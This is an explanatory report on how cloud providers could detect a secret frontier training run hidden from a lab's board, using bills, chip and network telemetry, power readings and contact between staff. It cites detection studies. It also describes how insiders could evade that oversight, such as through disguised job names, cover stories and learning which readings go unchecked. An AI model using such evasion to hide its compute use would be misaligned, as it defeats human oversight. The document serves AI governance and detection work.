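UK merger law distinguishes three degrees of control over a company. Material influence, the weakest, is the ability to affect its policy. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice, and legal control comes with a controlling stake.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry. By March 2025 it judged that Microsoft had a "high level" of influence but not control, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing. It found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA gave particular weight to Anthropic's ability to buy computing and distribute its models elsewhere. The CMA took the same approach to Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

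These findings are about who can steer a laboratory's commercial policy, and a company can do that without knowing what the laboratory's researchers are working on. The CMA noted that OpenAI itself decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. A secret project would therefore not need Microsoft's approval, so Microsoft would not learn of it through a request for approval.

A provider's influence could help once one of its employees becomes suspicious. OpenAI would find it hard to ignore questions from Microsoft, its largest investor. Google would have less leverage over Anthropic, which could move some of its work to another supplier.

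### The seat that Microsoft gave up

Microsoft's formal position on OpenAI's board has changed several times. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements omitted the right. Microsoft still had an informal link through the investor Reid Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023.

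On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, without telling Microsoft beforehand. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider, and it had regular contact with OpenAI's senior decision-makers. The episode shows how little a provider may hear about a matter that a few people want to keep quiet. It is an imperfect guide to secret projects, because here the directors kept the secret, whereas a secret project would deceive them.

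Altman returned within days. Afterwards, Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the board's meetings. An observer normally receives the board's papers and listens to its discussions but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A company spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, and that there would be regular meetings with stakeholders about progress, safety and security.

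A board observer from Microsoft would have known what the directors believed, and worked for the company that held the records of the machines. Hardly anyone else was in a position to compare the two. The observer would not have heard about a secret project in board meetings, because the directors did not know about it. But if the board's papers described a cluster as serving ChatGPT users, and a colleague at Azure mentioned that it had been training a model for six weeks, the observer could have spotted the contradiction.

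This would have taken some luck, because observers usually have to keep board papers confidential, which limits what they can discuss with colleagues, and a senior executive does not normally follow the use of individual clusters. Regular stakeholder meetings are still a poor substitute for an observer seat, because OpenAI chooses what to present and Microsoft does not see what the directors have been told.

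### Asking for something that nobody has announced

A few days after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that his company could carry on without OpenAI if it had to. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said, adding that Microsoft had all the rights it needed.

Less than a year later, the two companies were arguing about what those rights meant in practice. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Competitors were eager to know how OpenAI had taught it to do so. The Information reported in March 2025 that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, had complained angrily on a video call the previous autumn that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it did this. He argued to OpenAI staff on the call that the company was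 failing to keep its side of the deal. The story relied on unnamed sources, and it does not establish whether OpenAI broke the contract or Suleyman wanted more than the contract gave him.

With the weights and the inference code, Microsoft's engineers can run an OpenAI model and study its behaviour. But nobody can tell from the weights what data OpenAI used, how it scored the model's attempts or which approaches it tried and abandoned. To learn that, the engineers need documents or conversations with the people who did the work.

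Suleyman knew what to ask for because OpenAI had announced o1, Microsoft's staff could try it, and it plainly worked differently from earlier models. If Microsoft had trouble getting documentation for o1 under one of the most generous agreements in the industry, it would have no chance with a model known only to OpenAI's chief executive and four engineers. Even if Microsoft had a valid right to that model, its staff would not know there was anything to request.

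Microsoft and OpenAI have become more direct competitors. TechRepublic reports that their old contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so OpenAI has more reason to answer only the questions Microsoft asks.

A contract can partly solve this problem by requiring the laboratory to report every new model without being asked. OpenAI's disclosure obligations may work this way, at least for some models. But an employee still has to compile the report, and if that employee is one of the insiders, they will leave the model out. A company lawyer working from the internal schedule, where the insiders have entered their run under the name of an approved experiment, will report that experiment in good faith.

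The omission would probably put the laboratory in breach of contract. That would not worry people who expected never to be caught, but it could matter to an engineer or lawyer who was already uneasy about the project. They could point to a specific broken promise and to another company with a right to complain about it.

The provider could also check the report against its own records. If the models on the list would have needed about 100 million accelerator-hours to train and the laboratory had used 120 million for training, the provider could ask about the other 20 million. The laboratory could easily attribute them to failed runs and small experiments, which use a great deal of computing and leave no finished model to report. To investigate further, the provider would need to know whether those hours went to thousands of small jobs or to a single large one.

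## What bills and machine records reveal about a training run

A laboratory's bill can come to the same total whether the laboratory ran thousands of small jobs or one large one. But providers also keep records of how their machines run, which they need to find faults, balance the electricity supply and plan repairs. An engineer could often use these records to pick out the large job and work out roughly when it began, how many accelerators it used and whether it was training a model.

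### Five kinds of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the data that providers hold or could hold on their customers into five categories, using privacy policies and conversations with large and small cloud companies. The last column of this table adds what each kind of data could show about a training run.

| Data | Examples | Why the provider has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, payment details, login times, internet addresses | To bill the customer and prevent fraud | Which company, and sometimes which employee, used the service |
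| Billing records | Type of machine, hours of use | To charge the customer | How much capacity the customer had |
| Cluster-level data | Power draw, traffic between nodes | To maintain the equipment | Whether the capacity is in use, and probably the type of work |
| Node-level data | How busy each accelerator and its memory are | To find faults and run the service efficiently | The type of work and the amount of computing, more precisely |
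| Workload-level data | Code, training data, settings | Providers do not normally collect it | What the customer is building |

The identity records would do little to expose a secret project at a well-known laboratory, because the laboratory's account is genuine. They might not even identify the engineer who started a run, since a large laboratory normally uses its own software to divide machines among its researchers. If the researchers log in to that software rather than the provider's, the provider may see only one account for the whole cluster.

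Bills for reserved capacity show only that the laboratory had the machines. To know whether the laboratory was using them, the provider needs another measurement, such as electricity use. An accelerator draws considerably more power when working than when idle, although its power draw is not strictly proportional to the amount of calculation.

Internet traffic, which providers meter and sometimes charge for, is a simpler clue. A cluster that serves a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers, whereas Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to have little contact with the outside world. Suppose the chief executive has told the directors that 20,000 accelerators are serving customers, but hardly any requests are reaching them. That explanation would be hard to believe, though it could still be partly true, because a laboratory also runs models for its own purposes, such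 as writing material to train other models.

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They learned that providers often collected cluster-level and node-level data and used it to understand customers' workloads so they could make their services more efficient.

CoreWeave now includes such data in its standard service. Its monitoring product, Observe, gives temperature and power readings for individual Nvidia GPUs and shows each node's traffic with the internet. Customers get all this without setting anything up, and CoreWeave promises them, "You see what we see." Its dedicated teams monitor the customer's entire cluster. Technicians at a provider like this would have access to the relevant readings on the day a hidden run began.

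Observe can also match hardware readings to jobs in Slurm, a program that many research groups use to schedule work on a cluster. A Slurm record normally includes a job's name, the account that submitted it and the machines it used, so it would help show who ordered a run. The shared view that CoreWeave promises covers measurements of performance, server status, storage and networking, but may not include job or account names. Even if it does, insiders who had disguised their run as an approved experiment would presumably have entered the same false name in Slurm.

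CoreWeave has connected Observe to Weights & Biases, a tool researchers use to track their training runs. The connection puts alerts about failed machines on the researchers' graphs. It does not necessarily let CoreWeave's staff read those graphs, but CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases in 2025, so a laboratory that uses both products may be keeping its machine records and training results with the same company.

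### Picking out one large job

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a system that finds individual training jobs from network traffic alone. Huawei needed the system for maintenance. Its engineers knew which machines each customer had rented, but not how many jobs were running on them or which machines belonged to which job, so they had trouble finding the cause when training slowed down.

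The system uses records of which two addresses exchanged data, when, for how long and how much. Network switches can collect these records without touching the customer's code. The system relies on how engineers divide up a large training run. They often use data parallelism, in which each of many groups of accelerators has a full copy of the model and processes different data. They may also use pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers among several accelerators that pass results from one to the next. With either method, accelerators in the same job keep exchanging data, while those in different jobs don't need to.

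The analysis then takes four steps:

1. Collect about a minute of traffic and put any two accelerators that exchanged data in the same group. If A exchanged data with B, and B with C, all three belong together.
2. Merge groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. Traffic between accelerators inside one server never reaches a switch, so a single job can at first look like several.
3. Sort the links by type. Within a training step, a pipeline link carries messages of one constant size, while a data-parallel link carries messages of various sizes.
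4. Use the bursts of data-parallel traffic, which come at the end of each training step, to build a timeline of the run.

On a cluster of 2,880 accelerators, the system found 19 separate training jobs, which the users confirmed. With one minute of data, it classified every link correctly in five jobs of 1,024 accelerators each. Its timeline of another job of that size differed by less than 0.3% from one based on the job's own logs. Jiang and colleagues tested the system only on internal users' jobs because they could not obtain outside customers' settings to check its results.

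A provider with such a system could therefore tell that 20,000 accelerators had worked on a single job for six weeks rather than on thousands of experiments. It might also be able to roughly estimate the model's size from network traffic. In data-parallel training, the accelerators exchange a correction for every weight at each step, so the traffic grows with the number of weights. Jiang and colleagues did not attempt this estimate.

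Huawei has used the system since October 2024 on a platform meant for training, so the tests did not measure how well it distinguishes training from inference. American providers may not have a comparable system, but they could probably build one, since Jiang and colleagues report that most providers of training platforms already monitor their networks in this way.

### How the view depends on the service

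Providers rent out the same hardware in several ways, and these differ in how much of the software the provider runs.

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and one physical server can host several. The provider runs the layer underneath, while the customer controls the workloads inside. *Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly by people at Microsoft, calls these workloads "essentially opaque" to the cloud platform. The platform typically learns only the type of virtual machine and perhaps a label, such as one that allows the provider to shut it down at short notice. The researchers surveyed a major cloud provider's internal teams about what their workloads needed and got answers for 188 of 990 workloads.

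"Opaque" here refers largely to what customers want, such as how much delay they can tolerate or whether their work could move to another region. Providers measure how busy virtual machines are and try to infer the rest. Huang and colleagues question the accuracy of these inferences.

How much a provider can see depends more on who runs the monitoring software than on whether the machine is virtual. With a bare-metal server, the customer gets the whole physical machine, with no provider software between the operating system and the hardware. CoreWeave runs Kubernetes, a program for managing groups of servers, directly on bare metal and still offers readings from every chip. A laboratory that installed all of its own software could leave the provider with little more than the power and network readings taken outside the servers.

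Managed training services, such as Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI, give the provider a larger role. The customer submits a training job, and the provider's software launches it and can add machines. The provider's systems must therefore record at least when the job starts, which machines it uses and where its code is stored. But Jiang and colleagues report that, for privacy reasons, such platforms hide details like the method of parallelism from the provider's engineers, leaving them with a "black-box view".

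A laboratory that writes its own training software probably prefers to rent plain infrastructure. In *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads*, Canini, Benson and colleagues (2025) explain that such a customer has to place the jobs, choose the communication software and recover from failures, and that the provider lacks details such as communication patterns and changes to the training settings. The researchers, two of whom work at Microsoft, propose that customers and providers share more information to save money and energy. They were still arguing for this in October 2025, so customers were probably not routinely telling providers much about their jobs.

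A landlord who leases a building to a laboratory, as Anthropic plans for some of its data centres, may have no access to the chips or the network. But a large training run affects the building's electricity supply. Thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in unison. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), these sudden changes reach the building's power distribution, the substation and the connection to the grid.

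Power swings are most revealing when one job fills the site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes substantial swings across a whole data centre when a single pretraining job occupies most of the cluster. A hidden run on a tenth of the machines would cause much smaller swings. Operators also have good reason to remove the swings, which can damage equipment and disturb the grid. The same paper describes a program that draws up to 800 watts to even out the load, and reports that it completely removed the swings caused by training on a large cluster. A landlord might therefore see steady power draw for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

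### How much computing a run used

A provider can estimate the size of a run from four numbers:

operations = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

An operation is a single calculation, typically a multiplication or an addition. Peak speed is the largest number of operations an accelerator can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves. Accelerators spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so utilisation is well below 100%.

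For example, a US executive order of 2023, which the government revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 34% utilisation, over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), each H100 performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.64 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives about 37,800, so a run at the threshold would need roughly 38,000 H100s.

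In a footnote, Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s for the same 90 days and utilisation, but they do not state the peak speed they assumed. The numbers used here give 38,000. Getting 60,000 would require a peak speed of only 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a utilisation of 21% or a run of 57 days.

A provider could easily be wrong by a similar margin, because utilisation varies between runs and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles with less precise, 8-bit numbers. A bill doesn't show whether the customer uses 8-bit numbers.

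The hidden six-week run on 20,000 accelerators comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations if they are H100s at 34% utilisation. That is a quarter of the old reporting threshold and close to what outsiders have estimated for GPT-4.

From the bill alone, a provider can calculate only the maximum amount of computing a customer could have done. That limit is enough to rule out a frontier training run for nearly all customers, but it rules out almost nothing for a leading laboratory. At the same utilisation, Anthropic's 1.2 million H100 equivalents could perform 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, enough for about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

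Machine records let a cloud provider estimate the computation used in a training run with much less guesswork. Network traffic can show which accelerators worked on the same job, and readings from the chips can show how busy they were. The estimate is still only an upper limit on the computation that went into the finished model, because the accelerators may have repeated work after a crash or spent time on calculations that contributed nothing.

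### Telling training from inference

Providers have a commercial reason to know whether a cluster is training models or running them for users (inference). Servers rarely all draw their maximum power at once, so a provider can connect more of them to a power supply than it could support at full load. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres that found about 21% headroom for adding servers this way with inference, but only about 3% with training, because accelerators in a training run peak together. A provider that mistook training for inference could therefore overload its equipment.

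Early experiments on recognising workloads tried to identify which neural network a job was training. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, collected 3,430 labelled training jobs from a research cluster, with seven GPU measurements for each, including power, temperature and memory use. The networks came from ten families, designed for images, language or other data such as molecules. One of their programs identified the right network in 93% of test cases from a minute in the middle of the job, but in only 82% from the first minute, perhaps because all jobs begin by loading data. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, summarised the whole recording instead and identified the right network in more than 95% of cases.

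Heim and colleagues cited the 95% figure as evidence that providers could classify workloads. But all of these jobs were training runs, so the figure does not show that a program can tell training from inference. It is more relevant to identifying what a customer is building, but the program chose from a list of networks it had already seen, and a laboratory's new design would not be on the list. Heim and colleagues also cautioned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than a provider would encounter.

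Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the distinction directly. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200, using up to eight GPUs at a time. Of these, 867 were training (nearly half disguised as something else), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They then fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training from 30 seconds of readings.

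The program was right 98.2% of the time, and it was almost as accurate with only five seconds of readings. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it without examples from one GPU model and then tested it on that model, it still classified more than 99% of undisguised work correctly. So a provider might not have to retrain the program for each new generation of chips.

Training stands out because it requires more calculation for the same amount of text. To produce an answer, a model passes the text forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which determines how to change each weight and takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Training on a text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as processing it. Rahman and Tajdari also cite the power headroom study, which used data from Microsoft's Azure, as evidence that the difference is visible in large commercial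 data centres.

The program wrongly flagged 3.1% of the samples that were not training. At a large provider with 100,000 accelerators doing inference, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms every 30 seconds. The provider could identify training much more accurately by looking for thousands of accelerators that exchange data and that the program flags for days. This works if the errors are random, but more data will not help if the program consistently mistakes one kind of inference for training.

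Reinforcement learning presents a further difficulty. Laboratories use it heavily, but it is not among the categories of training that Rahman and Tajdari describe. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Making the attempts is inference, so the same project may look like inference on some machines and training on others.

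Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power from outside the chip. They clamped a sensor around the cables that feed a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered inference and three kinds of training with 17 openly available language models, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, although it had not seen the tested models before. About 55% of the recordings were of training, so always answering "training" would have been about 55% accurate. The best clue was the dip in power when the chip updates the weights in each training step, which mostly involves moving data in and out of memory.

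Such a sensor would help a provider if the customer controlled the software that reports the chip's own readings, as may happen on bare-metal servers. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and installing a sensor on each of 20,000 chips would take considerable work.

Putting one meter on the whole building would be far cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what such a meter would record. A large training run's power use swings about once a second, so their program searches the readings for a regular rhythm. The program tracks the rhythm as it drifts, for example when a chip overheats and slows the others down. From five minutes of simulated readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms for 1% of the sites that mainly ran inference.

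The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the program found only a third of the runs. An ordinary electricity meter that records a total every 15 minutes would be too slow, so a landlord who wanted to detect training would probably have to install a faster one.

These results are less reliable than those from real chips. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working data centre. They took the pattern of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of how AI affects the electricity grid, which notes that real data for the next generation of data centres are not public. They devised the pattern of inference themselves and did not check it against real recordings. Their simulated run accounted for 90% of the site's peak AI power, whereas insiders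 would probably use a modest share of a large site. The program also detects any regular rhythm, including that of some inference, such as when servers process a large batch of documents in step.

In all three of the 2026 experiments, deliberate disguise made training harder to detect.

### Purpose and approval

A provider can thus tell how much capacity a laboratory is using and, with some effort, usually whether a large job is a training run. But training is normal at an AI laboratory. Evidence of it would expose the insiders if they had told the directors that the machines were serving customers, and would support their story if they had described the run as an approved experiment.

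The records show very little about what a model is for. Suppose a laboratory trains two models of the same design on the same number of accelerators. One is a general assistant trained on a broad selection of web pages, and the other is a tool for breaking into computers, trained mainly on descriptions of software flaws. The accelerators would multiply matrices of the same size and exchange the same volume of updates to the model, so the power and network readings would look almost identical. The provider could tell the models apart only if it saw the code or data, or if the laboratory proved what it had used, perhaps with the help of confidential computing.

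The records do not show whether the board approved a run. But a director could ask the provider for the ten largest jobs of the past quarter, with their dates and numbers of accelerators, and compare that list with the runs the board knew about.

The director would have to ask for the detailed readings before the provider discarded them. Nine readings a second from each of 20,000 accelerators come to about 650 billion over six weeks. A provider has to keep its invoices for years, but it has little reason to store such detailed readings once the machines are running properly. A year later it might have only daily averages, or only the invoices.

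## What engineers and account teams learn by working with the customer

A laboratory's engineers explain some of their work to the provider's staff in order to get help, so the provider learns things that bills and power readings don't show. FTC staff found that the partners exchanged technical information through regular contact, including emails and meetings between teams. In written answers to the agency, one company described meetings where product and business staff could answer questions, suggest improvements and give updates on performance and finances.

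Engineers and account teams may also remember a troublesome run long after the provider has deleted the detailed readings. How much they know depends mostly on what the customer has to tell them so that they can do their jobs.

### Support engineers

Large training runs break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a hidden run on 20,000 accelerators would stop about 400 times in six weeks. Software can handle nearly all of these interruptions, and Meta needed significant manual work only three times. But on rented machines the provider's technicians have to replace the broken parts, and if the software can't find a fault, the provider's engineers have to talk to the customer's.

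FTC staff found that laboratories met regularly with their providers to "resolve issues that [were] blocking" them. A typical developer outside these partnerships might have to pay extra for this much attention.

To restart a stalled run, a support engineer needs to know which machines it was using, when it stopped and what errors appeared. The engineer often also needs to know how the job divides the model among the accelerators. From these details, the engineer can tell that the job is training and roughly how large the model is. The engineer doesn't need to know what the finished model is for or what data the laboratory is using.

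A support engineer who thought the machines were serving customers would look for the wrong kind of fault. Insiders who have told their directors that the machines are serving customers therefore have to tell the provider something different.

The insiders also have to decide who will ask for help. A large laboratory usually has an infrastructure team that deals with the provider. If that team handles the repairs, more colleagues will come into contact with the hidden run. If an insider contacts the provider directly, its support staff will have the name of someone involved, possibly someone they have never dealt with before.

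### Capacity planners

A provider may need several years to obtain land, electricity and chips for a large site, so its planners need forecasts of how many accelerators of each kind its biggest customers will want, and where and when they will want them.

Planners can also infer something about the type of work from the forecasts. A large training run needs many closely connected machines, while a laboratory may prefer to run inference nearer to its users. Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic, for example, includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe. If a laboratory said that a new site would serve users but asked for the dense network that training requires, a planner might notice the mismatch.

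The provider that called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" was writing about forecasts of this kind. It expected the forecasts to help it improve its chips, networks, software and data centres, and so compete. The documents FTC staff reviewed showed that providers gained non-public insight into what the most advanced AI systems would need.

Executives sometimes talk about the size of these systems in public. In 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and said the machine ranked among the five largest publicly known. At the company's Build conference in May 2024, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, compared the system that trained GPT-3 to a shark, the one for GPT-4 to an orca, and the newest one to a whale, but he didn't give a number of chips.

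Amazon says Project Rainier, the cluster it built for Anthropic, had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips at launch. According to an automatic transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Ron Diamant, the chip's chief architect, told a conference audience in 2025 that a million were running, both training Claude models and serving them to users.

The executives clearly knew how large the systems were and which family of models they were for. But these were flagship projects that both companies were willing to publicize. A hidden run on a tenth of Project Rainier would not change the number of chips, and Diamant's description of what the chips were doing would still be true.

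A laboratory's forecast may also leave out the hidden project because the planners who prepare it may not know about the project. The provider might then see the laboratory run short of machines sooner than forecast, though this would hardly have seemed suspicious during the shortage of 2026.

### Account managers, and what Microsoft knew about OpenAI in 2018

An account manager negotiates prices and tries to win more of the customer's business. If a customer wants a special price, the account manager can ask what it is for.

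Court documents show such a negotiation in unusual detail. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued the company for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case made many of Microsoft's internal emails public. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents. Musk's side selected them to support his claims, so they are only a partial record of what Microsoft knew.

In August 2016, when OpenAI was still Amazon's customer, an internal Microsoft presentation gave the terms of that deal, $50 million of computing for $10 million, and the month the contract was due for renewal. Unlike data centre technicians, sales staff who want to win a customer have a strong reason to find out about its other suppliers.

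Microsoft won OpenAI's business by offering $60 million of computing for $10 million. OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU-hour, against a list price of $1.15, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million over three years, based on an assumed rate of use. By August 2017, Microsoft executive Brett Tanzer was warning that OpenAI would use all the computing in half that time.

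OpenAI also told Microsoft why it needed so much computing, which was to train an AI system to play the video game Dota 2. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. In August Sam Altman asked for computing worth about $300 million at list prices, to train teams of five AI players. At $1.15 per GPU-hour, this would buy about 260 million GPU-hours, or roughly 30,000 GPUs for a year.

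In this case, Microsoft had reached all four levels of knowledge. It knew how much capacity OpenAI wanted, that the work was training, what OpenAI was building and who was asking for it. But Altman had a strong reason to explain the project, since he wanted Microsoft to pay for most of it. Microsoft calculated that the deal would cost it about $150 million and turned it down. Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology in return for more support. Insiders who used reserved capacity would not have to negotiate a price, so they would not have this reason to explain their work.

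Microsoft's executives could only guess at some of the reasons for the Dota project, even though it was so open. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, suspected that it was partly meant to demonstrate Musk's fears about powerful AI.

They knew far less about the rest of OpenAI's research. In a January 2018 email quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), Nadella told colleagues, "Overall I can't tell what research they are doing." He complained that Microsoft was renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing that helped its own work. Scott wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

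Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year before. He named OpenAI's two main areas of work as games and robots that learned by watching, and did not mention language models, though he may have been describing what he saw on that visit. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, and GeekWire reports that Nadella and Scott later decided to invest because of this line of research. OpenAI had no need to hide this work from Microsoft, but the first GPT used so little computing that it probably never came up in a negotiation.

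The emails date from before Microsoft invested in OpenAI and gained rights to its technology, and by the 2020s Microsoft knew much more. But several of today's suppliers have a relationship with their customers more like Microsoft's with OpenAI in 2018. Anthropic may tell SpaceX, a short-term supplier, little more than OpenAI told Microsoft then.

Closer partners exchange information more casually. In early 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask how many people had subscribed to ChatGPT. Altman replied that it had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI's capacity allowed, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people. A provider's chief executive can get sensitive figures without going through an account manager, though the person who answers could be one of the insiders.

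### Chip designers

Accelerators take years to design, so their designers have to predict what future models will need. A laboratory working on those models can help the designers predict better.

Amazon's Trainium chips come from Annapurna Labs, a chip company that Amazon bought in 2015 for $350 million, according to Semafor. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that its engineers were working closely with Annapurna's designers on future Trainium chips. Anthropic's engineers were also writing kernels (small programs that carry out particular operations on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers) and contributing to Neuron, Amazon's software for Trainium.

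According to Amazon, its engineers and Anthropic's were in touch almost daily by April 2026. They discussed everything from small speed improvements to the architecture of the next chips, and Anthropic gave feedback based on its training of Claude. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis say that Anthropic was heavily involved in designing Trainium2, and that the chip is becoming close to a custom product for Anthropic.

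SemiAnalysis also links Trainium2's high memory bandwidth per dollar to Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. A designer who hears why a customer wants more of it may therefore learn where the customer's research is heading, perhaps well before the customer trains the models.

The conference talk that Kazuya transcribed includes other examples of what designers have to know. An Amazon product manager said that models were handling inputs of more than a million tokens and that customers were doing more reinforcement learning. Many customers also used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network. Those parts often sit on different chips, so Amazon added switches to its Trainium3 servers to let the chips exchange data faster.

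Details such as input length and the amount of traffic between chips describe what the customer is building only in a narrow technical sense. They apply to a whole generation of models, and a designer can use them without knowing what any one model is for.

At the same event, Jonathan Gray of Anthropic showed the audience a kernel in detail, including a change that had made one of its operations 13% faster. But he joked that he wouldn't go through Anthropic's model architectures because the company still had some trade secrets. He was speaking in public, so we can't infer from his talk what Anthropic shares with Annapurna in confidence.

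What designers learn can reach senior people at the provider. FTC staff found notes from one provider's board meeting that highlighted early access to hardware innovations through its partnership. A cloud company's directors may therefore hear about a laboratory's technical ideas even if the laboratory's own directors don't know about a hidden run.

However, the insiders would have little reason to involve chip designers. A six-week run has to use chips that already exist, and a model similar to the laboratory's public ones could use the same kernels. If the hidden model had an unusual design, the insiders might need new kernels, and asking for help with them could reveal that something new was under way.

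With better tools, a skilled engineer among the insiders could solve many problems without talking to anyone at Annapurna. Amazon's software shows customers what each part of a Trainium chip is doing, down to the nanosecond, and Diamant announced that Amazon would publish the code of the compiler that turns kernels into instructions for the chip.

### Employees placed inside the other company

FTC staff found that at least one partnership provided for the companies to exchange employees. These employees could join teams at the other company, develop products with them and spend most of their time on this work. One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property.

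Much of what engineers know about training models is hard to write down. A document can give the final settings of a run, but someone who sat with the team will also know which settings failed and why the team chose the final ones. Microsoft complained that OpenAI had not documented how o1 learned to reason, which suggests that a provider may miss a lot without people who work with the lab's engineers.

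Another document that FTC staff reviewed described an interest in having senior data scientists and engineers work with the partner to make inference faster, improve fine-tuning, support model training and study new architectures. An engineer who supports training needs some idea of what the model should be good at to tell whether a change has improved it. These staff would also meet the people who set the priorities, and might hear who had asked for a run and what reason they gave.

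An embedded engineer is the member of the provider's staff most likely to learn what a laboratory is building and who ordered it. They could also pick up hints that no support request would contain, such as two colleagues no longer coming to the weekly meeting, or a block of machines that is always busy without anyone on the team knowing why.

But the laboratory's own staff could notice the same things, and the insiders have to deceive them anyway. A visitor is probably easier to keep out than staff, because everyone knows the visitor's employer may be a rival. Nobody would think it odd if an Amazon engineer at Anthropic were not invited to a meeting about an unreleased model.

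The exchange can also benefit the insiders. A laboratory engineer placed with a provider could learn which machine readings the provider's staff check and which they ignore unless something breaks.

### Code names and cover stories

Companies often use code names for sensitive work. According to GeekWire, OpenAI called its plan to change its corporate structure "Project Watershed", a name that wouldn't reveal the plan to an outsider. A support engineer could spend weeks helping with a training run and know it only by a code name, since any name is enough to refer to the job.

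Staff who do learn more usually have to keep it confidential, sometimes even from colleagues. A laboratory has good reason to insist that the people who repair its cluster don't talk to the provider's own model developers, and technical controls may limit what the repair staff can open. These restrictions protect the laboratory's legitimate secrets, but they also make it less likely that two employees will combine what they know.

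The FTC's evidence on personnel mostly concerns help that the laboratories wanted. They needed their clusters repaired and their chips improved, and in return they told the provider what it had to know. This shows that a great deal of information can pass between the companies when both benefit. It is weak evidence about a project that its managers want to hide, since they can accept slower chips and longer delays instead of sharing information. The Microsoft emails are more useful on this question because they show that in 2018 Microsoft's chief executive could not tell what most of OpenAI's research was, even though OpenAI wasn't trying to hide it.

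The provider may be most likely to notice something odd when its account team prepares for a meeting with the customer, as staff share what they know. Suppose a support engineer mentions a six-week training run on 20,000 accelerators. The account manager has just heard from the laboratory that it is desperately short of machines for its users, and a planner has received its request for more. Someone might then ask why the laboratory doesn't stop the run and use those machines to serve its users.

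The others, however, could reasonably answer that laboratories train new models even when they are turning customers away. If the account manager asked about the run anyway, the question would go to the usual contact at the laboratory, who would look up the run in the internal schedule and find an approved experiment.

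## What keeps a provider from seeing more

Contracts usually forbid a cloud provider's account team from opening a customer's files just to find out what a six-week training run is for. Even staff with a good reason may have to ask the customer first, and they cannot access some machines at all.

### What the contracts protect

Cloud contracts distinguish what a customer puts on the machines from the records the provider collects by running them. The provider promises to leave the customer's material alone but keeps much more freedom to use its own records.

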